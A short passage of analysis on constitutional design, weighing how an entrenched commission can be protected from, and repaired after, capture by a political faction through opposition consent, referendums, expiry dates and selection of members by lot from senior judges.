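The first two remedies do not help once a faction has taken over a fair rule, because they apply only when parliament adopts it. A sensible design would therefore combine opposition consent at adoption with a referendum route and an expiry date later, and would keep the commission's membership out of the entrenched text. If the constitution guaranteed that a commission existed but let each new parliament replace some of the commission's members with the opposition's agreement, a government with 120 seats could begin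 to repair it without finding 14 more votes. An opposition made up of the former captors could still refuse, so the design would need a fallback, such as drawing the new members by lot from the senior judges, which works only if the captors did not choose the judges too.
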